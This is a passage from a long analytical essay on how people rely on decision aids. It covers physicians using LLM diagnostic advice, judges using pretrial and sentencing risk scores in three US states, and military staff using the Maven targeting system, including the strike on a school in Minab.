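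Training did not make these physicians immune to automation bias. It may have reduced the bias, but the trial had no untrained group to test this. It also had no group without a model. The physicians' average reasoning score was 73.3% even though half the advice was wrong, compared with 42.6% for physicians without a model in the earlier Pakistani trial. The comparison is rough because the cases may have differed in difficulty, but it suggests that physicians who would struggle with a case on their own could gain from a model that sometimes misleads them.

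The same research group has since repeated the experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.1, and tested a possible remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 trained physicians again received recommendations with errors in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, and a score and a traffic light that rated each recommendation. The ratings averaged the judgements of three language models from different families. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

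The ratings can help only when the other models detect the mistake. They may detect an error a researcher has inserted more easily than one that arises naturally, because models trained on similar material may make the same errors. The protocol, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), also specifies advice generated beforehand instead of a live conversation, so the physicians could not ask the model to justify its answer. Doing so might have exposed the error or made it more convincing.

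### What newer models would change

GPT-4o, the model behind most of these results, is more than two years old. A newer model should make fewer mistakes on a complete case, and it may also depend less on the person who supplies the facts. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) compares models on 61 cases, with and without context from an expert:

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with expert context |
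|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 96% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning setting | 83% | 97% |

Expert context improved GPT-4o by 35 points, almost twice as much as replacing the model with GPT-5 did. The context added only 14 points for the strongest version, so better models seem to close part of the gap, but not all of it, and members of the public cannot provide an expert's context. As the study's title indicates, a clinician's input can also steer a model towards harmful advice.

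Better models could therefore correct ChatGPT Health's underestimates of urgency and recover some of the accuracy lost in the Oxford study. A model that asked about missing symptoms, as a doctor does, might recover more. Even then, the user may not understand its conclusion or may choose a less likely diagnosis from those it suggests.

Ignored advice is a different problem. Experts considered 92% of AI Consult's red alerts appropriate, so a perfect model could improve only the remaining 8%. Officers did not fully follow the advice in about 80% of cases. Penda's coaching is the only measure in these studies that appears to have changed this behaviour on a large scale.

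The researchers in Pakistan wrote the errors themselves, so the physicians' response to wrong advice is also largely independent of the model's age. A better model would make such errors rarer. If physicians are right 90.5% of the time with sound advice and 62% with wrong advice, a model that is wrong in 5% of cases would lower their accuracy by only about 1.4 points compared with a perfect one, to about 89%. But if rarer errors led them to stop checking and follow every wrong recommendation, their accuracy would fall to about 86%.

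Two other randomised studies from 2026 suggest that the effect depends on when the advice arrives. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a model listened to simulated consultations and made suggestions while physicians were still questioning the patient. The researchers found signs of over-reliance and concluded that the value of such a tool may depend on how its output enters the physician's reasoning. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot that patients used before they saw a specialist. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish notes written by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes written by those who did not. The researchers take this as evidence that physicians did not copy the chatbot's assessments, but the notes would also have been hard to distinguish if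 physicians had ignored the chatbot.

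## Risk scores in the courts of Kentucky, Virginia and Wisconsin

It is harder to tell whether advice helps with judges than with doctors, because a judge who keeps someone in jail before trial never finds out whether that person would have come back to court. Three American states still offer useful evidence. Kentucky and Virginia changed their rules for using risk scores, and the dates of those changes are known, while researchers ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia changed their decisions in response to the scores, but researchers found no clear gain in accuracy or public safety in any of the three states.

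### What a score predicts

After an arrest, an American judge usually sets bail, the defendant's conditions for release before trial. Money bail requires a payment before release. Judges should set the lowest bail that will bring the defendant back to court and keep the public safe, so pretrial scores predict missed court dates and new arrests. In Virginia, judges see a score that predicts reoffending when they sentence people for nonviolent felonies (felonies are the more serious class of crimes).

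| | Kentucky | Virginia | Dane County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Bail | Sentence | Bail |
| Facts used | Criminal record, current charge, address, means of support | Offence, age, past convictions, employment | Nine risk factors |
| What the judge receives | "Low", "moderate" or "high" | A score and a sentencing recommendation | Two six-level scores, a yes-or-no warning of violence and a recommendation |
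| What researchers compared | Decisions before and after a 2011 law | Sentences with and without the score | Cases in which the judge did or did not see the scores |

These risk scores are simple statistical tools. Kentucky officials fitted a regression model to the state's records and turned it into a checklist of yes-or-no questions that add points. Dane County, Wisconsin, uses the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), whose developers derived its weights from 750,000 observations. The weights stay fixed until someone revises the tool, so researchers can study a change in the rules of use while the software stays the same.

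The scores can affect whether a defendant stays in jail. WisContext's *Data-Driven Tools Increasingly Aid Judges In Pretrial Jail Decisions* (2019) describes a man whom a judge released after nearly two weeks in the Dane County jail, partly because his scores indicated a fair chance of returning to court and a good chance of staying out of trouble.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, distinguishes a prediction, which ranks defendants by risk, from a recommendation, which also requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable. A tuberculosis programme makes a similar decision when it chooses a threshold for follow-up tests. Two states that use the same score but set different thresholds could give judges opposite advice about the same person.

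### Kentucky's 2011 law

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, where Albright works. In early 2011, a court officer interviewed the defendant, added up the points and telephoned a judge within 24 hours of the booking. Totals of 0 to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The officer described the alleged offence and the defendant, and could mention the risk level but did not have to. Judges did not hear the point total, and they decided in a few minutes.

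Kentucky's House Bill 463 took effect on 8 June 2011. It required judges to consider a defendant's risk level, and it recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. Judges could override the recommendation if they gave a reason, and a few words on the telephone, such as "flight risk", were enough.

The recommendation to release defendants without money bail covered 90% of cases, but judges had been granting such release in only 32%. Albright calculates that a threshold matching their existing practice would have covered only scores below 4, instead of below 14. The legislature was using the score to change policy as well as to inform judges.

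Among low- and moderate-risk cases, the share released without money bail rose from 31% to about 46%, while the share among high-risk cases hardly changed. Judges therefore still required money in about half of the cases where the law recommended against it. They overrode the recommendation more often in cases with higher scores. Albright's estimates imply that they did so in about a quarter of cases with no points and in seven out of ten with 13 points.

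Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied the same law in 2018. She found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect, but that more than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, The Intercept (2020) reports. Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways".

Albright's data end in June 2013, so they miss most of this decline. Some of the decline also happened with a different score, because Kentucky replaced its scoring tool in July 2013. Still, an evaluation that covered only the first few months would have greatly overstated the law's lasting effect.

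The law also changed who had to pay bail more than it changed who was released. Stevenson found that the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and that missed court dates and pretrial crime also increased. Many people who no longer had to pay would probably have been able to pay anyway. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compared Kentucky and Virginia and found that the scores had done little to reduce incarceration in either state and that judges varied widely in how they used them.

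### Why judges followed advice they could ignore

Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the public may hold the judge responsible, but nobody can show that a detained defendant would have behaved well. Kentucky elects its judges, so they have a reason to care about this difference.

Her model makes the argument precise. Let p be the chance of misconduct if the judge releases the defendant without money bail, and M the cost to the judge's reputation if it happens. Let d be the chance that the defendant stays in jail because of money bail, and D the cost to the judge of having detained someone. The judge requires money when:

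p × M > d × D

Suppose p is 10%, M is 10, d is 50% and D is 1. The left side is 1 and the right side is 0.5, so the judge requires payment. Now suppose a recommendation to release lowers M to 4 because the judge can point to the law. The left side falls to 0.4, so the judge no longer requires payment, even though the judge's estimate of the risk is the same.

To test this, Albright had to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the risk level, since some judges might have first heard the level only after the law made it compulsory. She used the boundary between 5 and 6 points, where the level changes from low to moderate but the recommendation stays the same. The difference in the rate of lenient decisions across that boundary was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 afterwards. The ratio of these differences suggests that judges were already using the risk level in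 about 80% of cases before the law.

Both the risk level and the recommendation change between 13 and 14 points. Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions at that threshold by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, or 30% to 40%, after allowing for the 20% of cases in which the risk level was probably new to the judge. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with minor offences who scored zero points. The judges must already have known that these people were low-risk, so they can have learned little from the score.

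This is good evidence that a recommendation does more than convey a prediction, but weaker evidence that blame is the reason. Judges may have followed the recommendation because it was in a statute, because explaining a departure from it took slightly more effort, or because it indicated how much risk the legislature would accept. Any of these would also make judges more lenient without changing their predictions.

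### The same score in different counties

An earlier version of this analysis compared white and Black defendants in Kentucky. Before the law, judges treated the two groups similarly when their risk level was low or moderate:

| Low- and moderate-risk cases | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Released without money bail before the law | About 31% | About 30% |
| Estimated increase from the recommendation | 17.5 points | 9.4 points |

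Black defendants had higher scores on average, so fewer of them qualified for the lenient recommendation. If judges had always followed the recommendation, that difference would have produced a 3.3-percentage-point gap in lenient bail across all cases. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

Most of the unequal response came from differences between judges. When the analysis allowed each judge to respond differently to the law, the racial difference shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges in counties with more Black defendants had responded less to the recommendation, whatever the defendant's race. This might reflect how much political protection they thought the recommendation gave them. But rural and urban courts also differ in many other ways, and the link with race was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for those differences. The 2025 version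 leaves the racial comparison out of its main text.

A statewide rule can widen a racial gap even if each judge applies it equally to Black and white defendants. Testing the score for bias would not reveal this, because defendants with identical scores received different decisions depending on where police arrested them.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced its risk score for nonviolent felonies in 2002, hoping to keep more low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores changed judges' sentencing but did not detectably reduce incarceration or improve public safety. According to the paper's 2019 version, sentences grew longer for people with higher scores and shorter for people with lower scores. As in Kentucky, judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

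Stevenson and Doleac attribute part of the disappointing result to judges' leniency towards young defendants. Young people reoffend more often, so youth is a major risk factor in the score. Judges have traditionally treated it as a reason for mercy, because they consider young people less responsible for their actions. Some judges sentenced young defendants more harshly after the score was introduced, but judges were generally more lenient with them than the score-based recommendations.

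A judge who gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence may fully agree with the prediction, because the score measures the chance of another crime, while a sentence also has to reflect how much punishment the person deserves. A researcher who counted the short sentence as a prediction error would underestimate the judge's competence. Virginia could have reduced the conflict between risk and deserved punishment by leaving age out of the score, but the score would then have predicted reoffending less well.

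Racial disparities are harder to explain in this way, because judges have no legitimate reason to punish Black defendants more. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises research in which Virginia judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same risk score. Having the same score therefore did not ensure equal treatment. This finding alone does not show that the score widened the gap, which could have existed before 2002.

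A lack of local services may also have limited what judges could do. *Judging Risk* (2020), which includes a survey of Virginia judges, considers a "treatment-resource hypothesis". If a judge wants to send a low-risk drug offender to treatment but no programme has a free place, prison may be the only practical choice. The record would still show that the judge had rejected the recommendation based on the risk score.

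### The outcomes that nobody observes

Suppose a court releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 140 of them, or 20%, miss court or commit a crime. Nobody knows how the other 300 would have behaved, so the court's records can't show how well the judge spotted risk. If the judge is good at it, far more than 20% of the 300 would have missed court or committed a crime. If the judge detained people arbitrarily, only about 20% would have, and about 240 people went to jail unnecessarily.

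The formula for reliability in use cannot be applied to detained defendants, because the same gap in the records makes it impossible to tell whether each piece of advice was right. The gap also means that an override does not prove algorithm aversion, since the advice may have been wrong.

The Kentucky studies avoid part of the problem because they measure judges' decisions, which are recorded for everyone. They show that the law changed decisions, but not which of the changed decisions were right. The rise in missed court dates does not show this either, because some increase is likely whenever more people are released. In Virginia, most people convicted of nonviolent felonies eventually leave prison, so researchers can follow them afterwards. But someone serving a longer sentence has less time to reoffend, which makes it hard to compare one person's sentence with another's. Comparing sentencing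 with and without the score at least shows whether adopting it brought an overall gain.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), by Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues, analyses a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, a judge either imposes cash bail or accepts a signature bond, a promise to return that requires no deposit. The paper counts a decision as correct if the judge gives a signature bond to someone who would behave well with one, or imposes cash bail on someone who would not.

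The figures below are hypothetical. They show how two random groups of 1,000 defendants can reveal a change in the number of mistakes:

| Decision and outcome | Judge without the score | Judge with the score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no misconduct | 560 | 600 | +40 |
| Signature bond, misconduct | 140 | 150 | +10 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 250 | −50 |

Because the groups are random, each contains about the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond. With the score, 40 more of these people received one, so 40 fewer must have faced cash bail unnecessarily. Ten more people also received a signature bond and then committed misconduct. The score therefore prevented 40 mistakes and caused ten, a net reduction of 30, regardless of how the people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond.

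The method can show only the difference in the number of mistakes between the groups, not the total. It also requires the score to affect defendants' behaviour only through the judge's decision. A court can give the ten new mistakes more weight if it considers a crime by a released defendant much worse than an unnecessary demand for cash. In this example, the score would stop being useful if each new mistake counted more than four times as much as an unnecessary demand for cash.

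### What the Dane County trial found

An early analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found that showing judges the PSA had little overall effect on their decisions. It found some signs that the score made judges more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men with high scores, but no substantial effect on racial differences. The data were preliminary, and a few differences between subgroups can easily arise by chance.

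The later analysis found that the PSA's recommendations did not make judges' decisions about cash bail more accurate. Following the PSA automatically would have made the decisions worse. Based on the earlier analysis, one reason may be that the recommendations are too severe unless a county considers misconduct before trial very harmful.

The trial may have underestimated how much the score could help judges who had never used one. A judge who sees the score in some cases could learn which facts raise it and consider those facts in the other cases, which would make decisions in the two groups more alike. Cash bail is also an imperfect measure of detention, since some people pay it and leave. A county whose judges already released most low-risk people would have less to gain from the score than one that routinely required cash bail.

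### Local knowledge or inconsistency

Judges who depart from a score may have learned something at a hearing that the score leaves out, such as a defendant's mental health or the details of the charge. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that in some settings, human discretion has corrected an algorithm's bias. The Dane County result also supports discretion, because the judges made better decisions than the PSA would have made alone.

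The best evidence against letting judges override algorithms comes from a large mid-Atlantic city where judges also received recommendations. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of recommendations to detain high-risk ones. When they could overrule the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it did, even though they had information it lacked.

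To deal with the unobserved outcomes, the researchers compared judges with the algorithm at the same release rate. They asked whether the people a judge released committed more misconduct than an equal number chosen by the algorithm would have. The researchers had to estimate how some detained people would have behaved by extrapolating from the available data, so their answer depends on more assumptions than the comparison between two random groups in Dane County.

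Both studies could be right, because an algorithm can rank people by risk better than a judge does and still give worse recommendations if its designers set the threshold for release too strictly. Comparing the algorithm and judges at equal release rates removes the effect of that threshold, whereas the Dane County comparison includes it. A court with a good score and a poor threshold might therefore benefit more from changing the threshold than from getting its judges to follow the recommendations more often.

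Override rates alone cannot show whether judges have useful knowledge. Kentucky's judges mostly overrode advice to be lenient, while those in the mid-Atlantic city mostly overrode advice to be strict. In Kentucky, at least, this is partly because of where the legislature set its threshold relative to judges' existing habits. Some overrides also seem to have little to do with the defendant. Albright cites a finding by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang that judges become harsher after the police arrest an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime.

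Judges may also be trying to protect their court's standing. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) examines how concerns about legitimacy affect judges' use of pretrial scores. Relying on a score that misrepresents a defendant's risk can undermine a judge's authority, so judges may have reason to set scores aside even if the scores are accurate on average.

The evidence supports giving judges some discretion, but it doesn't support assuming that they generally use it well. Leniency towards young people in Virginia reflects a consistent principle, and a few judges in the mid-Atlantic city did at least as well as the algorithm. It is much harder to defend treating people with the same score differently depending on their Kentucky county. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk scores in court, finds that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial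 and sentencing decisions, and that there are large gaps in research on how judges' responses vary. Kentucky's initial rise in lenient bail was more than modest, but much of it faded.

A court could learn more from its overrides if it recorded a specific reason for each one. For example, it could check whether defendants released because they had a stable home returned to court more often than others with the same score. A reason like "flight risk" is too vague because it only restates the judge's conclusion. Reasons for detaining someone would still be hard to check unless another judge released similar people.

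Kentucky later removed the judge from some decisions. Under its Administrative Release programme, introduced between 2013 and 2017, people arrested for certain minor offences were released automatically if their risk scores were low. As in the automatic mode of an air-defence system, the outcome depended on criteria that officials had chosen in advance. This prevented judges from overriding the scores inconsistently in those cases, but also from overriding them for a good reason.

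## The Maven Smart System from one Army corps to a war and allied headquarters

The Maven Smart System is software that helps American military staff find targets and plan strikes. One Army corps developed its use in exercises, and US Central Command later used it to help choose targets in the 2026 war against Iran. Outsiders have no records for Maven comparable to the court records that let researchers see how Kentucky's judges responded to a change in the rules. Most of the public evidence concerns how fast Maven works and how few people it needs, rather than how often the resulting decisions are right.

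### From sensor data to a strike

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video with software, because it had far more cameras than analysts. Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, which combines and analyses data, became the main partner. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Maven Smart System as the platform that combines the project's outputs with other intelligence.

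Computer-vision models scan satellite images and live drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts are responsible for checking the labels. Maven shows the detections on a map alongside data such as radar tracks, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces. When a user selects a target, the software compares the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects on the same screen. Staff previously needed eight or nine separate systems for this work.

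Maven gained language models in late 2024, when Palantir and the AI company Anthropic brought Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks. The models appear to let users ask about the data in ordinary language, find patterns across thousands of detections and develop possible courses of action. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) also reports that Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes.

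The model may soon change. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that restricted Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which requires military suppliers to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Anthropic has challenged the label in court. A different model could give better or worse advice to the same staff under the same rules, so evidence gathered with Claude would only partly apply to its replacement.

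### The Scarlet Dragon exercises

The 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation designed for rapid deployment, worked out much of how to use Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The exercises began in 2020 as a way to find targets in surveillance data and pass them digitally to a unit that could fire on them (MeriTalk, 2024). Soldiers started with basic simulations and progressed to firing live rounds at practice targets (Probasco, 2024, *Building the Tech Coalition*).

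Developers worked in 90-day cycles that matched the exercises, and engineers sat beside soldiers to teach them the software and hear what frustrated them. When changing weather made one algorithm less accurate, soldiers noticed and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw their accuracy fall.

This is encouraging evidence about b, the chance that an operator decides correctly when the advice is wrong. But these operators had helped shape the system and could talk to its developers. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users by May 2025, and CSIS puts the current number at about 80,000, based on Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months. Few of the newer users can have had that involvement or access.

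### Twenty people and two thousand

Probasco reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven performed as well as one that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell handled targets that American forces had to hit quickly, and many people regard it as the most efficient in US military history. CSIS repeats the claim as the most striking public measure of Maven's effect on productivity.

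Neither publication defines "performance" or explains how it was measured. Probasco's team interviewed people involved in the project and attended one development exercise. She writes that General Erik Kurilla, who commanded the corps and championed the project, judged progress by the efficiency of targeting. The comparison therefore probably concerns speed or the number of targets processed. It is also unclear whether the 20 include everyone whose work the cell relied on, such as engineers and image analysts elsewhere.

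Even if the staffing figures are right, they don't measure errors. An exercise could, because its organisers know what each practice target is and can count the ones that a cell misses or misidentifies. They could also add schools and hospitals with misleading records to test whether staff would spot a protected site. Probasco gives neither error counts nor results from such a test.

Army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If a cell of 20 people split the decisions evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. That could be enough time to confirm a tank in a clear photograph, but not to find out whether a building has changed hands.

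### Published accuracy

The main public figures on Maven's accuracy come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Air Force Times reported that Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. CSIS writes that Maven's performance has improved dramatically since 2024 "by all accounts", but gives no newer accuracy figure.

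These figures provide q, the accuracy of the advice, and the accuracy of people alone. The missing number is R, the accuracy of analysts who use Maven. Suppose they accept 95% of its correct labels. To reach the 84% they achieve alone, they would also have to correct more than two-thirds of the wrong ones:

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.675 = 0.84

They would have to correct even more in poor visibility, although people probably also do worse in those conditions. A single percentage also doesn't show how many errors were missed objects and how many were false detections.

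A system with 60% accuracy can still be valuable if nobody would otherwise look at the images. In 2022, an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery. Software that finds only some of the vehicles in those images may find more than analysts who can open only a tiny fraction of them. This is a good reason to use Maven for searching, but a much weaker reason to accept its labels when deciding whether to fire.

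### US Central Command in the war against Iran

Kurilla later led US Central Command (CENTCOM), which directs American forces in the Middle East, and brought elements of Maven with him, C4ISRNET reports. There, a much larger organisation used the familiar software. At its Florida headquarters, an intelligence directorate keeps a database of thousands of possible targets and lists of protected sites such as schools. Other staff match weapons to targets, assemble a war plan and turn it into daily orders, according to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya.

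| | Corps exercises | CENTCOM in Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | About 20 people in a targeting cell, with engineers nearby | Several directorates at a regional headquarters |
| Rules | Approval through the chain of command | Approval by commanders, with less time to finalise targets |
| Tempo | Periodic exercises in 90-day development cycles | More than 1,000 targets in the first day |
| Data | Military and commercial sensors, practice targets | 179 sources by 2024, and a target database with old entries |
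| Public results | Staffing comparison | Number of targets hit |

The war began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, by the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That total shows how many targets CENTCOM could attack, but not how many its staff had identified correctly.

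### The case for rapid adoption

Officers who favour Maven argue that it lets staff work faster without thinking less about each target. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If software did all the collecting, staff could process more than 30 times as many targets and spend as long thinking about each one. Probasco adds that the manual process gave people many chances to make mistakes as they copied information and requested permission.

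Speed also has military value. Admiral Brad Cooper, who now leads CENTCOM, says AI tools help leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". If American forces can quickly choose new targets after each attack, Iran has less chance to repair its defences. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a programme of record, meaning a formal programme in the Pentagon's budget. He wrote that the United States had to invest immediately to keep its advantage in decision-making.

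Whether speed harms accuracy depends on whether commanders use the time they save to examine each target more carefully or to attack more targets. Officials interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) said the US administration demanded an overwhelming assault on Iran, which left less time to finalise targets.

More targets also mean more errors unless the error rate falls. If one target record in 1,000 wrongly described a civilian site as military, a list of 13,000 would contain 13 such errors. A command that attacked a tenth as many targets would have one or two errors to find and more time to find them. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that as AI tools become routine, armed forces may give up human consideration in order to act faster.

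### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school had its own website and stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until it was walled off between 2013 and 2016.

An American analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note did not reach commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. American targeting doctrine includes an optional staff check of the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether CENTCOM did this check for the school.

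The Pentagon began a full investigation in March. Officials say that it has been all but complete for several months, but Pentagon leaders intend to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. What the public knows about Maven's part therefore comes from officials, most of them unnamed:

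| Claim | Who makes it | What supports or disputes it |
|---|---|---|
| The United States hit the school | Officials, after an internal review | The government has not publicly accepted responsibility |
| Outdated intelligence led to the strike | Officials in several reports | Accounts from March and September agree |
| An AI-generated list included the school | Klare, citing CENTCOM's preliminary assessment | Klare also calls AI's role unclear |
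| Staff relied too heavily on Maven | Officials involved in the investigation | No published finding |
| Maven malfunctioned | No official cited in these reports | Palantir says there is no evidence of this |

A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and in another strike the same day. That finding concerns the lawfulness of the attacks and does not establish what Maven contributed.

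Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported in March that former military officials blamed people rather than AI for the strike. The September accounts put more emphasis on AI, but the two versions are compatible. People failed to update the record, and others may then have trusted Maven to catch the mistake. Most of the September newspaper reports rely on one Bloomberg investigation, so they do not independently confirm each other.

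According to that investigation, some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying such deficiencies (Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*). If both accounts are right, staff made an error of omission because they relied on a warning that Maven was not designed to give, and the absence of an alert was no evidence that a record was current. A more accurate object detector would not have helped, since it could have located the building perfectly while the database still listed it as a naval facility.

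Palantir has since built tools to look for such inconsistencies, and CENTCOM has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains ten with wrong records, and a new check has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It would flag nine of the ten, along with 99 sound records. Staff would investigate 108 targets instead of 1,000, but more than nine in ten warnings would be false. If each warning took an hour to resolve, clearing one day's list would take four or five analysts working around the clock. An order to strike faster could leave them without that time, and staff might trust the one bad record the check missed more than they would have without the check.

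### Allied headquarters

NATO members took part in a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023, and CSIS lists NATO allies among Maven's current users. Probasco attributes the allies' participation partly to a feature that limits what each person sees by role and security clearance. Maven can also use a language model to help staff apply the rules on sharing intelligence with foreign partners.

These features make it easier to work together, but they can weaken a second check. Two officers from different countries might review the same target while seeing different evidence. If a note about a school were available only to Americans, an allied officer could approve the target without knowing that anyone had doubted it. That approval would be much less reassuring than a second opinion normally is.

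A multinational headquarters also has to reconcile national rules on the use of force, and its staff will not all have had the same training. The cadet experiment suggests that operators with different backgrounds can respond very differently to the same wrong advice. CSIS and Probasco do not describe how allied headquarters changed their rules or tempo when they adopted Maven, or report any test of its accuracy with allied staff. The exercise shows that allies could connect to the system and use it, but does not show that the system is reliable.

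### Scope, data and people

Emelia Probasco, Helen Toner, Matthew Burtell and Tim Rudner wrote a framework for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, to help military commanders decide when to use AI decision support. Under the framework, commanders consider whether the system has a clear scope, whether its data support its conclusions, and what people and software can do together in a given context.

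Scope covers changes of setting, unclear uses and questions that no amount of data can settle, such as what an enemy will do. Maven's scope grew after the corps first used it to pass targets to artillery. CENTCOM used it to help plan an entire air campaign, and Maven's newer tools let staff build their own AI assistants. Success on a practice range provides little evidence that Maven will be reliable across such an open-ended set of tasks.

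The framework's data questions apply only partly to the Minab case. The data question in the framework's summary is whether the training data justify a system's conclusions, but the known error was in a database that staff consulted during the war. A commander could therefore have approved Maven's training data and still attacked the school. According to the framework, combat data are also scarce and often skewed, for instance by deception or by the location of sensors. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

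The framework's warnings about people fit the officials' account of Minab better. They include automation bias under stress, confident but false output from language models, and organisations that rush decisions because a tool seems easy to use. CENTCOM staff had a convenient system and an urgent order, and according to the framework, people are likely to rely on software too much in those conditions.

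The researchers recommend that commanders specify when and where staff may use a system. Operators would have to qualify for their roles, by examination if they take part in lethal operations, and units would need regular certification. Each unit would also have an officer responsible for recording and reporting mistakes. A qualification exam could have included a question on whether Maven checks the age of intelligence, which might have corrected the belief officials described. But the framework's summary reports no trial of these measures and gives no accuracy level below which a commander should stop using a system.

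Incident records would be more useful if the armed services shared them. Researchers found the weaknesses of Epic's sepsis model because hospitals could compare its alerts with patients' diagnoses. There is no public set of military test cases for comparing Maven with other systems, or one headquarters with another. Some secrecy is justified, because an enemy could exploit a list of the conditions in which Maven fails. But the Pentagon could publish error rates without naming the sensors or places involved, or it could let an outside body with security clearance check the results.

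### Reliability or fit

An analyst can check whether Maven has labelled a truck correctly, but there is no known correct answer to check a recommended plan against. Even the outcome doesn't show whether the plan was good, because the best available plan may fail and a bad one may succeed by luck. Pfaff (2026) therefore argues in *From Reliability to Fit* that reliability is the wrong standard for AI that generates plans or predicts what an enemy will do. Pfaff directs a research department at the US Army War College and is writing about Army command systems in general rather than Maven.

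He borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help to find, and mysteries, which do not. For mysteries, he would judge whether the staff, software and data together fit the environment in which they operate. He divides fit into three parts:

- Representational fit is whether the system presents relevant information accurately and clearly.
- Inferential fit is whether people and software produce plausible explanations that suit the situation.
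- Adaptive fit is whether feedback leads them to revise their picture of events and improve their decisions.

Commanders would assess all three repeatedly as conditions changed. The soldiers who switched off a failing algorithm in Scarlet Dragon are a good example of adaptive fit. Pfaff also cites an argument that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching it. If so, b would fall as q rises.

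His objection is stronger against tests of a model on its own than against reliability in use, which already includes the operators, rules and setting. Staff can also score many predictions together, even when they cannot prove any single one wrong. If a system put the chance of an enemy attack at 70% on 100 occasions and an attack followed on 45 of them, staff would know that it exaggerated the threat. To evaluate plans, researchers can give comparable staffs the same exercise with and without the software, then have independent officers judge the results.

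Fit is also hard to measure. Pfaff wants "cognitive resonance" between users and the machine's output, but he gives no scale or passing score for fit. A staff might feel that resonance because the software has helped them understand the situation, or because it has repeated what they already believed. The crew of USS Vincennes had a picture of an approaching attack that seemed coherent but was wrong. Fit therefore needs some outside check, which brings back part of the reliability standard Pfaff wants to move beyond.

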